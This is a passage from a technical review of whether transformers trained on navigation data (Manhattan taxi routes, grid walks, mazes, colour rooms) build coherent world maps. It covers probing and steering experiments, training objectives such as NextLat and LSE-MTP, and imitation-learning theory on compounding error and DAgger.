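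But a low steering score is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent the streets, although a high score is good evidence that it does. In a smaller random-walk model that the researchers followed through training, the top-five score fell from 59% to 32% while the probe's accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. They suggest that the artificial prompt suits the model less well as the model learns to use more of its earlier positions.

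### Thousands of directions in a small space

The model has 1,600 dimensions in which to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. The directions are packed much more tightly than that limit requires, with 90% of their variance in 244 dimensions. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48°.

Intersections with the same legal turns tend to lie close together. There are 104 sets of legal turns, and 91% of intersections are closer to the average for their own set than to the average for any other set. That figure is slightly inflated because each average includes the intersection being compared. In a simpler check, 61% of intersections had a nearest neighbour with exactly the same legal turns. Random neighbours would match much less often, since even the most common set covers only about 10% of intersections.

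This arrangement makes some errors harmless. If the model confuses two corners that both let a driver go only north or east, its next turn will still be legal. This helps explain how nearly all of a model's turns can be legal even though it sometimes misjudges its position.

### How the model loses its place

The model tracks its position mostly from its own recent estimates, rather than by recomputing it from the full list of moves. On rides of about 30 moves, removing the position information from all earlier steps cut decoding accuracy from 99.8% to 15%. Keeping it for only the last six steps restored accuracy to 92%. The model can therefore recover from a brief mistake, but after a series of bad estimates it has few good ones to use.

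Mistakes happen when the signal for the true position becomes weak compared with interference from other intersections. Suppose the signal has strength $w$, and another intersection's direction has cosine similarity $c$ with the true one. The overlap alone activates the wrong direction with strength $cw$, so interference $n$ makes it the stronger of the two when

$$n > (1 - c)\,w.$$

A typical signal in Beckmann and colleagues' measurements is about 430. At that strength, interference of 160 would make the model confuse the true intersection only with those whose similarity to it is above 0.63, which usually share many of its legal turns. In the worst group of failures, the median signal is 171, so the same interference could activate any intersection with a similarity above 0.06, which may have completely different legal turns.

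The signal is weakest when the driver has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from the destination. Such states make up only 0.1% of states in ordinary random walks, but 5.4% of states on the uniformly drawn trips used to produce the tangled map. They account for 57% of the trips that leave the map. The test with lowest-ranked detours also pushes the driver into these states, because the least likely legal turn usually leads away from the destination.

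To test this explanation, the researchers added the correct intersection's direction to layer 11 after every move. The share of uniformly drawn trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, so the correction removed about two-thirds of the failures. Losing its place therefore explains most of the model's illegal turns on those trips. Success with detours rose from 63% to 72%. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, so the correction removed only about a third of the compression failures. The remaining compression failures could come from errors in the map, or from interference that an edit at one layer doesn't remove.

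In addition to its street map, the model has a separate two-dimensional representation of the direction to the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of trips of 18 to 32 moves that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%. This failure would look like evidence of a bad map if we counted only completed trips.

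These results support a more favourable view of the random-walk model's map than Vafa and colleagues took, but they don't make the model's directions any more reliable.

### The shortest-path models

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the models trained on exact and noisy shortest paths, and to the small random-walk model that Teoh and colleagues trained. "Position edit works" gives the share of intersections where the edit succeeded in more than half of cases.

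| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks, large | Random walks, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and width | 12 × 768 | 48 × 1,600 | 48 × 1,600 | 48 × 384 |
| Intersections decoded on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Position edit works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Street probe finds next intersection | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% | 81.9% |
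| Exact set of legal turns recovered | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Error when steering the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° | 17.3° |

The noisy shortest-path model and the large random-walk model differ sharply here too, despite their identical architecture.

Some of the measures exaggerate the gap. The first row uses averaged activations and counts an intersection only if decoding is right on 90% of visits. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, averaging identified 54% of positions correctly, while a trained linear probe identified 92%. The model's activations therefore contain the position on most familiar routes, which agrees with the high probe accuracy that Vafa and colleagues found. Recovering the exact set of legal turns is also a harsh test for a shortest-path model, since drivers in its data may rarely take some of those turns.

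The position edit is a fairer comparison because the shortest path is usually the direct street when the destination is one move away. The test therefore rarely requires a turn that a model trained on shortest paths would tend to avoid. Across all cases, the edit raised the success rate from 4% to 27% for the shortest-path model and from 6% to 32% for the noisy one. For the three random-walk models tested, the rate rose from almost zero to between 82% and 87%. The shortest-path models may use position in a form that these edits can't easily change, but the results give little reason to think that they have the same map as the random-walk models, just expressed differently.

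They do have a fairly good compass. This is consistent with the five-by-five grid results, where a model could predict goal-directed routes from the remaining displacement alone. In the small random-walk model tracked through training, a compass and the sets of legal turns also developed before precise positions. After 3,000 weight updates, that model recovered the exact set of legal turns for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections could be decoded correctly on at least 90% of visits.

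### Predicting the next hidden state

Researchers have also tried to make the map more coherent by changing the training objective but not the routes. Teoh and colleagues developed Next-Latent Prediction (NextLat), which trains a transformer to make its next internal state predictable, and applied it to the random walks.

The transformer first reads the route and produces a final-layer vector $h_t$ at each step, called the hidden state, which it uses to predict the next token as usual. A small three-layer network then receives $h_t$ and the move that actually followed, and predicts the next hidden state $h_{t+1}$. Training penalises the distance between this prediction and the hidden state that the transformer really produces. The small network repeats the step from its own prediction, up to eight moves ahead on the Manhattan routes. A further penalty compares the next-token probabilities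 that follow from the predicted and actual states. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{next state}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probabilities}}.$$

Training compares the predicted hidden state with the actual one, which it treats as a fixed target. Otherwise, the transformer could reduce the penalty by making all its hidden states alike. The small network is not needed after training.

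Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token and next-state predictions are both exactly right, $h_t$ contains everything in the history that matters for the future. One can predict a token from $h_t$, use that token to compute $h_{t+1}$, and continue to the end of the route without looking at the history again. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that two histories reaching the same corner produce the same $h_t$. A hidden state that stored the full list of moves would still allow both predictions to be exactly right, since the small network could add each new move to the list. Any tendency to merge histories must come from the limited size of the networks and how training proceeds.

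The table compares NextLat with next-token training and with ordinary multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens. The first three rows come from Teoh and colleagues, and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues, who ran the original tests.

| Measure | Next token | Multi-token | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes on new pairs | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Compression | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
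| Valid routes with 75% random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Compression, original test | 0.52 | not tested | 0.56 |
| Success with 75% lowest-ranked detours, original test | 77.5% | not tested | 78.5% |

The difference between the 0.71 and the original random-walk score of 0.50 can't all be credited to NextLat, because the next-token baseline already scores 0.65. The two studies also differ in architecture and training length, and Teoh and colleagues limited the test to destinations at most 50 moves away, while the original test allowed up to 100.

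That limit probably explains much of the difference between the baseline's scores of 0.65 and 0.52. In a sample of Beckmann and colleagues' compression pairs for the large random-walk model, 72% passed when the destination was within 20 moves, but only 6% passed when it was more than 60 moves away. Removing the farthest destinations therefore raises the score without changing the model.

Longer training also helped more than the new objective, NextLat, on some tests. When Beckmann and colleagues trained the small network themselves with next-token prediction, its success rate with detours was 59.5% after roughly 0.6 passes through the data and 77% after about four. Compression rose from 0.33 to 0.48 over the same period. NextLat added one percentage point to the success rate and 0.03 to compression.

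NextLat has a clearer effect inside the network. The street probe's accuracy rose from 82% to 95%, as expected from an objective that rewards predicting what follows each move. On uniformly drawn trips, the share of steps at which the wrong intersection was most active fell from 0.56% to 0.24%. NextLat seems to improve the stored streets and position tracking, although these gains have only a small effect on the original behavioural tests.

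### Looking several turns ahead on shortest paths

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* tests a related method on the shortest-path routes. The method builds on ordinary multi-token prediction, which can make a model represent histories with a shared future more similarly, but can also blur distinctions between them. For example, in a small linear model trained only on the routes A→C→E and B→D→E, training on two steps at once strengthened the connection from A to D, even though neither route contains that step, because C and D both lead to E.

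The method, called LSE-MTP, adds constraints to prevent such shortcuts. The transformer produces a hidden state and predicts the next token from it. For each later token, up to eight moves ahead, a separate layer predicts a future hidden state from the current one, and the usual output layer turns this prediction into token probabilities. Training penalises the squared distance between the predicted state and the state the transformer produces after reading the actual moves in between. It also penalises the predicted state's distance from the target token's embedding, the vector that represents that token at the input. Both penalties have a weight of 0.1, and the extra layers are discarded after training.

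Its baseline is close to the original shortest-path model, with the same 12 layers and width of 768, though the researchers trained it for a fixed 30 passes. All the models scored below were trained on shortest paths, and those in the last two columns predict up to eight tokens.

| Measure | Next token | Multi-token | LSE-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy of position probe | 92.6% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
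| Compression | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Distinction precision | 0.357 | 0.293 | 0.285 |
| Distinction recall | 0.210 | 0.182 | 0.201 |
| Valid routes with 1% random detours | 69.2% | 71.6% | 73.3% |

The baseline's compression score of 0.108 nearly matches the original 0.10, so the researchers may have used the original calculation even though their written definition differs. With 1,000 trials per score, the gains in compression and detours are each only about twice the sampling error, while the fall in distinction precision is more than three times that error. The evidence that the method blurs different states is therefore stronger than the evidence that it merges equivalent ones.

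The detour score of 73.3% also overstates how well the model handles detours. If about 68% of the routes contain no detour, as in the original test, the model completes only about one in six of the routes that do. This score can't be compared with Teoh and colleagues' detour score, which comes from replacing 75% of the turns.

### How much these changes leave to the data

Both methods change the compression score much less than the type of training route does. In the original test, the shortest-path model scores 0.10 and the small random-walk model scores 0.52. NextLat raises the random-walk score by 0.03, and LSE-MTP raises the shortest-path score by about the same amount. Each gain is less than a tenth of the 0.42 gap between the two original scores.

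None of these studies trained NextLat on shortest paths, so it might help more there than it does on random walks. But both methods take their targets from the recorded moves. They can extract more information from the turns drivers take, but they add no examples of the turns that shortest-path drivers avoid, so a model would still have to infer those turns from other routes.

The data may also limit the random-walk models, since many of their failures occur late in a trip but far from the destination, and ordinary random walks contain almost no examples of this. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on more of these states. With the number of tokens and the architecture fixed, adding long trips with many detours to the random walks would show how many of the remaining errors come from this gap in coverage.

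## Small grid worlds and mazes: exploration, expert routes and changing maps

The Manhattan models all learned one fixed city. On a small grid, researchers can instead use a new map for every training sequence, so a model has to infer the map from the sequence.

Baumgartner and colleagues used 4×4 grids and gave the sixteen cells new two-letter names in every sequence. A walk might be written as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". Memorizing where "ab" lies is useless because the next sequence has different names, but some names soon become predictable within a walk. After "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh NORTH", the next name must be "ab" because the four moves close a loop, and a model has to add up the moves to predict it.

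All three models use the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture. The exploration model learned to predict a million random walks of 120 steps. The shortest-path model received a context walk that visits every cell exactly once, followed by a start and a goal, and learned to produce a shortest path between them. The fine-tuned model is the shortest-path model trained further with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as the context.

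### What the exploration model computes

Baumgartner and colleagues tested when the exploration model finishes adding up the moves by setting the activations of all the earlier direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer. They left the cell names and the latest direction unchanged. If the remaining layers still need the earlier directions, the model should fail to complete a loop.

For loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy was near zero when they made this edit in the early layers, but 100% when they made it at layer 8 or later. By then, the network must have moved the information it needs to other tokens. A linear probe on the cell names also recovers their coordinates best at layer 8 ($R^2 = 0.93$). In the last layers, the model instead groups the cells by their legal moves, into the same nine classes as on the five-by-five grid. The model therefore seems to work out the position first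 and then the moves it allows.

In another edit, the researchers copied the first layer's attention output for a direction token from one walk into another. In 97.4% of trials, the model then predicted the cell one step from the second walk's position in the copied direction. The first layer therefore provides something like the instruction "go north", which later layers apply to the current cell.

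The exploration model also has a shortcut. After two or three steps, it strongly favours going back the way it came, and its predictions are 100% accurate. Accuracy falls to 71% at around 11 steps and recovers to over 96% after more than 30. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the model is switching from the shortcut to its map. An ideal predictor's accuracy would not dip, because going back is always legal and so is never less probable than any other move. The model seems to stop using the shortcut before its map is good enough to replace it.

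### Whether exploration changed the shortest-path model

When Baumgartner and colleagues zeroed the direction tokens in the shortest-path model's context, accuracy recovered only gradually as they moved the edit to later layers. They conclude that this model continues to rely on the list of moves and never builds a map that can replace it. The fine-tuned model depended on the direction tokens in the same way, so, at least by this test, adding exploration did not change the strategy.

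It did make the strategy work in more situations. The shortest-path model scored 100% with the kind of context it had trained on and 0% with contexts of any other length. On 5×5 grids, it found only 3.6% of the routes that run straight from one edge to the opposite one. The fine-tuned model scored over 97% with contexts of 10 to 50 steps and found 78% of those straight routes. However, it found only 28.6% of routes longer than any in its training data.

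The limited variety of the original contexts helps explain the first model's failures. A 4×4 grid allows only 552 walks that visit every cell once, so a million examples repeat each shape about 1,800 times on average. The model could do well by recognising familiar shapes. Its activations suggest a shortcut of this kind, because they are almost identical for cells that mirror each other across the grid's horizontal axis.

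But the fine-tuning is a weak test of what exploration can do, because both shortest-path models learned only from errors on the final path. The fine-tuned model received random walks as context but learned to predict only efficient moves. Training it to predict the random walks as well might have changed its strategy.

The same difference complicates the comparison with the exploration model, which was trained on sequences of roughly 240 names and directions, while the average shortest path has only four cells. The intervention also tested different tasks. Completing a loop takes one prediction, but producing a route takes several, and the model may use the context again for each one. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explain how the shortest-path models fail.

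A destination does not by itself prevent a model from learning its position. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses walks that must end at a fixed point after 20 steps, with every valid route equally likely. The best forecast depends on how far the walker still has to go and how many steps remain. Small transformers trained on the first eight moves learned to average the moves so far,

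$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Delta_i = \frac{x_t}{t},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the displacement from move $i$ and $x_t$ is the position after $t$ moves. Together with a signal for the time $t$, this average gives the position.

In one version, obstacles leave only "up" and "down" available at three different positions, with the same probabilities at each. The transformers still represented the three positions differently, although the distinction doesn't help predict the next move. These walks have a goal but also highly varied moves, which suggests that the narrowness of shortest paths matters more than the fact that they have a destination. But there are at most 65,536 sequences of eight moves, so training could cover nearly all of them, and the study does not test unfamiliar ones. Recurrent networks predicted the same walks equally well but mixed position with other information, so how clearly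 a position shows up in the activations depends on the architecture as well as the data.

### Experts who correct novices

Like random walks, mistakes followed by corrections include states that experts avoid, as Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) show in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*. They used ten 20×20 grids, each with up to four rectangular hazard zones. An agent loses 20 points for entering a hazard cell and one point for any other step, and earns 100 points for reaching the goal.

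For each grid, Yu and colleagues trained one small transformer on 100,000 expert routes and another on 100,000 interactions between a novice and an expert. The expert takes the best route around the hazards, while the novice knows the goal but ignores them. In the interactions, the novice moves first, and the expert takes over once the novice has spent two consecutive actions in a hazard zone.

The expert-trained and interaction-trained models both did well when the direct route was safe. When that route crossed a hazard, the expert-trained models usually went around the hazard, while the interaction-trained models produced legal routes through it. This is expected, since the interaction-trained models' data includes novices who walk into hazards.

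The results reversed when a route started inside a hazard zone. The expert-trained models failed to produce valid routes, while the interaction-trained models often reached the goal legally, sometimes by the best route, even though no training route had started in a hazard.

This failure comes almost entirely from missing state coverage. Each cell has its own token, and the routes list every cell along the way, so the models don't have to track their position from moves alone. But going around a hazard zone usually loses only a few points, so experts almost never enter one, and hazard-cell tokens are nearly absent from their routes. The expert-trained models therefore had little chance to learn which cells lie next to a hazard cell. An imitator that strayed into a hazard cell by mistake would have the same problem, and its errors could then compound.

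### Labelling who is acting

Yu and colleagues then added tokens that mark who is acting. Expert routes begin with an "expert" token. Interactions begin with a "novice" token, and an "expert" token appears where the expert takes over. The words have no meaning at first and only separate the two kinds of behaviour.

The labels matter most when expert routes are rare. With only 500 expert routes among 100,000 examples, models trained without labels almost never found the best way around a hazard. Models trained with labels found it about 30% of the time when the prompt included the "expert" token. Without labels, the success rate followed the share of expert routes in the data.

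Without labels, a model has to predict a mixture of novice and expert behaviour, most of it from novices. With labels, it can learn to predict each separately, much as the chess models predict human games better by inferring the players' strength. The labels also mark the corrected part of each interaction as expert behaviour, which gives the model far more expert moves to learn from than the 500 complete routes contain.

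A control experiment supports this explanation. Yu and colleagues found that replacing the interactions with uncorrected novice routes worsened performance when experts supplied 5% of the data or less. Interactions are about 6% longer than the other routes, but they still gave better results when the researchers matched the number of tokens.

But models trained with a label on every route came to depend on the labels and failed completely when the prompt had none. Models trained with some of the labels hidden did as well without a prompt label as models trained without any labels.

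The labels mainly helped the models choose the right behaviour. The unlabelled interaction models already produced legal routes through the hazards, so they had learned which moves were possible. The study includes no probes or interventions that would show whether the labels also changed how the models represent the grid.

### Rooms that look alike

A model trained on random walks may predict almost perfectly and still be unable to plan. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) built 15×20 rooms with only four floor colours and a 4×4 patch that appeared twice in each room. The models were given colours and moves and had to predict the next colour. Since dozens of cells could share a colour, the models had to infer their location from the history.

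After training on 2,048 random walks in one room, a transformer predicted the next colour correctly 99% of the time. In the planning test, it had to find a shorter route between two points that were 300 steps apart on a new walk. It found one in only 29.5% of cases, and those routes were on average 16.8 times as long as the shortest possible.

This is weaker evidence about the transformer's map than it seems, because the planning scores depend heavily on a random search. The transformer predicts colours, not moves, so Dedieu and colleagues drew 100 random sequences of moves, had the model predict the colours along each, and checked whether any appeared to pass the target. In rooms with twelve colours, a transformer and an LSTM got exactly the same planning scores because the researchers used the same random moves for both. Even a perfect map might not raise the scores much.

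Their alternative adds a discrete bottleneck. After each colour, the network replaces the transformer's output vector $y$ with the nearest of 1,000 learned vectors, or codes,

$$\phi(y) = \arg\min_{k} \lVert y - d_k \rVert^2,$$

where $d_k$ is the $k$-th code. It must then predict what comes next from this code and the chosen moves alone. Counting which code follows which after each move gives a graph of the room, and an ordinary shortest-path program can plan on that graph.

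| Model | Next colour correct | Finds a shorter route | Length relative to the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 |
| Bottleneck, predicts one step | 98.9% | 6.6% | 1.0 |
| Bottleneck, predicts three steps | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 |

The bottleneck alone made planning worse. To predict one step ahead, the network can use the same code for any two cells whose neighbours have the same colours. This doesn't harm its predictions, but it joins distant parts of the room and creates many false shortcuts in the graph. Predicting three steps ahead separates most of these cells, just as looking two steps ahead separates all the cells of the five-by-five grid. Training the network to predict both the next colour and its own next code worked almost as well, with 99.2% of problems solved.

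All of these models learned from the same random walks, so the data contained enough information to reconstruct the room. Good planning also required a suitable training objective, a way to extract the graph and a separate planner. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) builds the graph into the model. The model trained only on observations and actions from walks in four grid worlds, and it recovered every real connection. However, the measure of recovered connections doesn't count false ones, the kind of error that ruined planning with the one-step bottleneck.

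### A new maze in every prompt

Maze experiments complicate the case against training on expert routes. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies et al., 2023) trained models on prompts that list every connection between neighbouring cells in random order, followed by a start and a target. The model must then give the shortest path, so the solutions contain no wandering or mistakes, but the maze changes with each example.

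From the same cell with the same target, the right move may be north in one maze and west in another, depending on connections several cells away, so a model can't use the Manhattan shortcut of learning one good turn for each intersection and destination. Across many mazes, expert solutions show different moves from the same cell, even though each solution shows only the best route. Training on many different worlds can therefore substitute for broad coverage of a single world, provided that the prompt describes the new world well enough.

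Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared a model trained on forking mazes with one trained on corridors that never fork. In the model trained on forking mazes, linear probes could reconstruct most of the maze from just the token that marks the start of the path. The other model developed no clear linear map. The table shows how both models performed on new 6×6 mazes with forks.

| Result | Trained on corridors | Trained on forking mazes |
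|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target | 94.5% | 99.2% |
| Crosses no walls | 37.5% | 84.0% |
| Follows the correct path exactly | 24.2% | 82.4% |

The corridor-trained model nearly always ended at the target but usually went through walls to get there. A corridor has no wrong turns, so training on corridors did little to teach the model the layout of the whole maze.

The comparison is confounded because the model trained on forking mazes had about eight times as many parameters and saw more mazes in training. The outer walls also never change, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they are. Still, the forking-maze model had the clearer map even though it learned only from errors on the solution path, while the corridor-trained model also learned from errors on the list of connections.

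These probes did not show whether the model uses its map. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested this on two larger models that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both models, attention heads in the first layer combine information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows it in the prompt. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation using a few features from a large set, and found features for individual connections.

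Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make a model route its path through the wall, as if the connection existed. Switching off the feature for a real connection worked less well. These edits are good evidence that the models use the represented connections to choose a path. But the representation is less of an achievement than the Othello network's board, which that network had to infer from moves. The maze prompt states each connection, so the model has to collect the connections into a map and use it.

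One of the two models could not solve mazes with more connections than its training mazes had. The longer lists of connections in the prompt ran past the positions it had trained on, as happened with the GPT-2 chess models beyond move 150. Switching on an extra connection inside the network, without lengthening the prompt, worked in 35% of cases, so some of the model's failures came from reading the longer list rather than from planning with an extra connection.

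### How many worlds are enough

*Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model trained on several worlds can use a prompt. The model can store each training world in its weights and use the prompt only to recognise which one it is in, or it can learn a new world's rules from the prompt.

They derive upper bounds on the prediction error in a new world after a prompt of $T$ steps. For recognition, the bound is

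$$\min\!\left[\frac{\alpha\,(|\mathcal{E}|-1)}{3\sqrt{T}},\; D\right] + M,$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of training worlds, $\alpha$ is a constant, $D$ is the largest difference between any two training worlds, and $M$ is the mismatch between the new world and the closest memorised one. For learning, with probability $1-\delta$ and a long enough prompt, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,|O|\,|S|\,|A|\,\log(4|O|/\delta)}{T}},$$

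where $|O|$, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions.

A longer prompt reduces the second bound towards zero, but it can't remove $M$ from the first. On the training worlds, $M$ is close to zero, so recognition can be enough if there are only a few of them. More worlds raise the bound for recognition but not for learning, so Wang and colleagues expect training on many simple worlds to favour learning. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove which method a network will adopt. They also assume that the prompt covers all states and actions evenly. The new world still has to be covered, but by the prompt instead of the training data.

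Dedieu and colleagues ran a fairly clean test of the effect of the number of worlds. They trained models on different numbers of 6×8 rooms, always with 8,092 walks and the same number of weight updates, then tested them in new rooms. The bottleneck model in the table predicts three steps.

| Training rooms | Plain transformer: next colour correct | Bottleneck model: finds a shorter route |
|---|---|---|
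| 200 | 42.6% | 3.8% |
| 500 | 59.5% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 86.4% | 11.5% |
| 2,000 | 97.7% | 69.0% |
| 5,000 | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| 10,000 | 98.5% | 97.0% |

The models trained on about 40 walks per room when there were 200 rooms, and only one or two per room when there were 5,000. Spreading the same amount of data over more rooms raised the transformer's score from 42.6% to 98.5%, so the amount of data can't explain the improvement.

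Similar shifts occur in simpler tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds that transformers move from memorising to generalising as the number of training tasks rises, both in linear regression and predicting draws from urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports separate memorising and generalising regimes in models trained on 8 to 1,024 random processes. In visual navigation, *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) finds that adding training locations improves success in unseen places, while more data from the same locations has a negligible effect.

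The new rooms in the table had the same layout as the training rooms and differed only in their colours, so a model could store the layout in its weights and use the walk to work out which colour went where. The models predict each colour's rank among the room's four colours, not the colour itself. To test how much the results depended on the combinations seen in training, Dedieu and colleagues chose 5,000 training rooms in which the colour in each of the layout's four regions never had one particular rank. A three-step bottleneck model was 98% accurate in new rooms that followed this pattern. Its accuracy fell to 57% when one region's colour had the rank that region lacked in training, and to 46% when all four did.

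## Imitation and offline reinforcement learning: how much coverage is needed

Roboticists call training a network to predict expert moves behaviour cloning. The network learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by supervised learning, with each recorded situation as an input and the expert's action as the correct label. Offline reinforcement learning starts from a fixed record that also gives a reward for each action. It looks for the policy that earns the most reward, even if nobody in the record followed it. Theorists in both fields have worked out how much of an environment the data must cover, and their results help to explain why data that is too narrow to be useful for one purpose can be enough for another.

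### How one mistake leads to others

A learner trained to imitate a human driver who keeps to the middle of the road will eventually steer a little differently, and the car will drift towards the edge. As Bagnell (2015) explains in *An Invitation to Imitation*, the training data contain few images from there, so the learner's next decision is likely to be worse, and the car may leave the road. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this change in the inputs covariate shift and the build-up of mistakes compounding error.

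Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Take a task of $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step $t$, measured in states that the expert reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the task. Until its first disagreement, the learner is in exactly the states the expert would be in, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. From then on we assume the worst, which is that every remaining step costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

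$$J(\text{learner}) - J(\text{expert}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = T^2\epsilon.$$

With an error rate of 0.01 and a horizon of 100 steps, the bound is 100, so the learner could waste every step of the task. If its errors had no effect on later steps, it would waste only one step on average. The table compares these two cases with two intermediate ones, all for an error rate of 0.01 on familiar states.

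| Steps | Errors stay separate | A second error undoes the first | No recovery after an error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 476 | 901 | 10,000 |

The third column uses a formula from a sequence-prediction example in which each output depends on the previous one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes this formula. The last bound is ten times the number of steps, so it is uninformative.

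Even if it never recovers from an error, a learner that errs equally often at every step wastes 37 steps out of 100. To waste all 100, a learner has to make its errors early. One that always gets the first decision wrong and every other decision right has an average error rate of 0.01 on the expert's states, but it never reaches those states after the first step. Such a learner is unusual, because a single demonstration would have shown it the right first move. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) similarly points out that one demonstration is enough to learn the task perfectly in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound is tight.

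### Counting errors per demonstration

The bound assumes a given error rate and does not account for the number of demonstrations the learner had. Later theory gives a more favourable answer by counting the demonstrations on which a policy would make at least one mistake, instead of counting individual mistaken steps.

Suppose the learner chooses from a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert's own, and keeps only those that reproduce all $n$ demonstrations. A candidate that would differ from the expert somewhere in a fraction $p$ of all runs survives with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. If there are $K$ candidates, then with probability $1-\delta$ every survivor has

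$$p \le \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{n}.$$

A run without a difference has no excess cost and any other run has at most $T$, so the expected excess cost is at most $pT$. With a million candidates, 2,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, $p$ is at most 0.0092. The expected excess cost is then at most 0.92 for a task of 100 steps and 9.2 for one of 1,000 steps, which is 0.92% of the number of steps in both cases.

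This works only if the learner uses the same policy at every step. If it had to pick separately from a million candidates at each of 100 steps, the bound on the excess cost would rise from 0.92 to about 69 and would again grow quadratically. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves a bound of this kind for cloning, of order $|S|T^2/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $N$ the number of demonstrations. For the shortest paths through Manhattan, with 21 million states, 2.9 million routes and about 38 turns per route, the bound is roughly 10,000 wasted turns per trip, far more than the number of turns in a trip. The trained network completes 99% of new trips because it generalises across states, which this bound doesn't take into account.

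The argument also requires that the expert's policy be on the list. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call this the easy regime and find that cloning does very well on the standard benchmarks because those benchmarks fall within it. They argue that real driving is often harder. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a cloned controller that receives its own last action may learn to repeat it. Repeating the last action predicts the recorded data very well, but once the controller brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

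When the learner can't imitate the expert exactly, the amount of damage depends on coverage. Suppose the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, and that one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Spencer and colleagues show that the excess cost of cloning is then at most

$$\min(T\,C\,u\,\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon).$$

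With the earlier numbers and $u = 1$, the first term is $C$. If the learner visits no state more than five times as often as the expert does, it wastes at most five steps out of 100. If it can reach a state that the expert never visits, $C$ is infinite and the bound is 100 again. An expert who sometimes drifts and recovers can therefore be a better teacher than a perfect one. Yu and colleagues found something similar on their grids, where models trained only on expert routes failed when they started inside a hazard zone.

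### Labels on the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed collecting the missing examples with a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a policy to imitate the expert from ordinary demonstrations. Then the learner acts, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action it would have taken. The method adds these labelled states to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. If the learner drifts to the edge of the road, the next dataset includes that situation with the correct steering.

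If a policy has an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the states it visits itself, its excess cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most it can cost the expert to recover from a mistake. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $T = 100$ and $u = 3$, the bound falls from 100 to 3. This comparison uses the same $\epsilon$ in both bounds, but DAgger's $\epsilon$ covers a wider set of states, and a simple learner may not fit them all as well as it fitted the expert's. The guarantee also applies to the best policy found over the iterations, which may not be the last one.

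The advantage also depends on the car being able to recover from a mistake. If one wrong turn sends it off a cliff, $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. Consistent with this, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that access to an expert who answers questions can't improve on cloning in the worst case.

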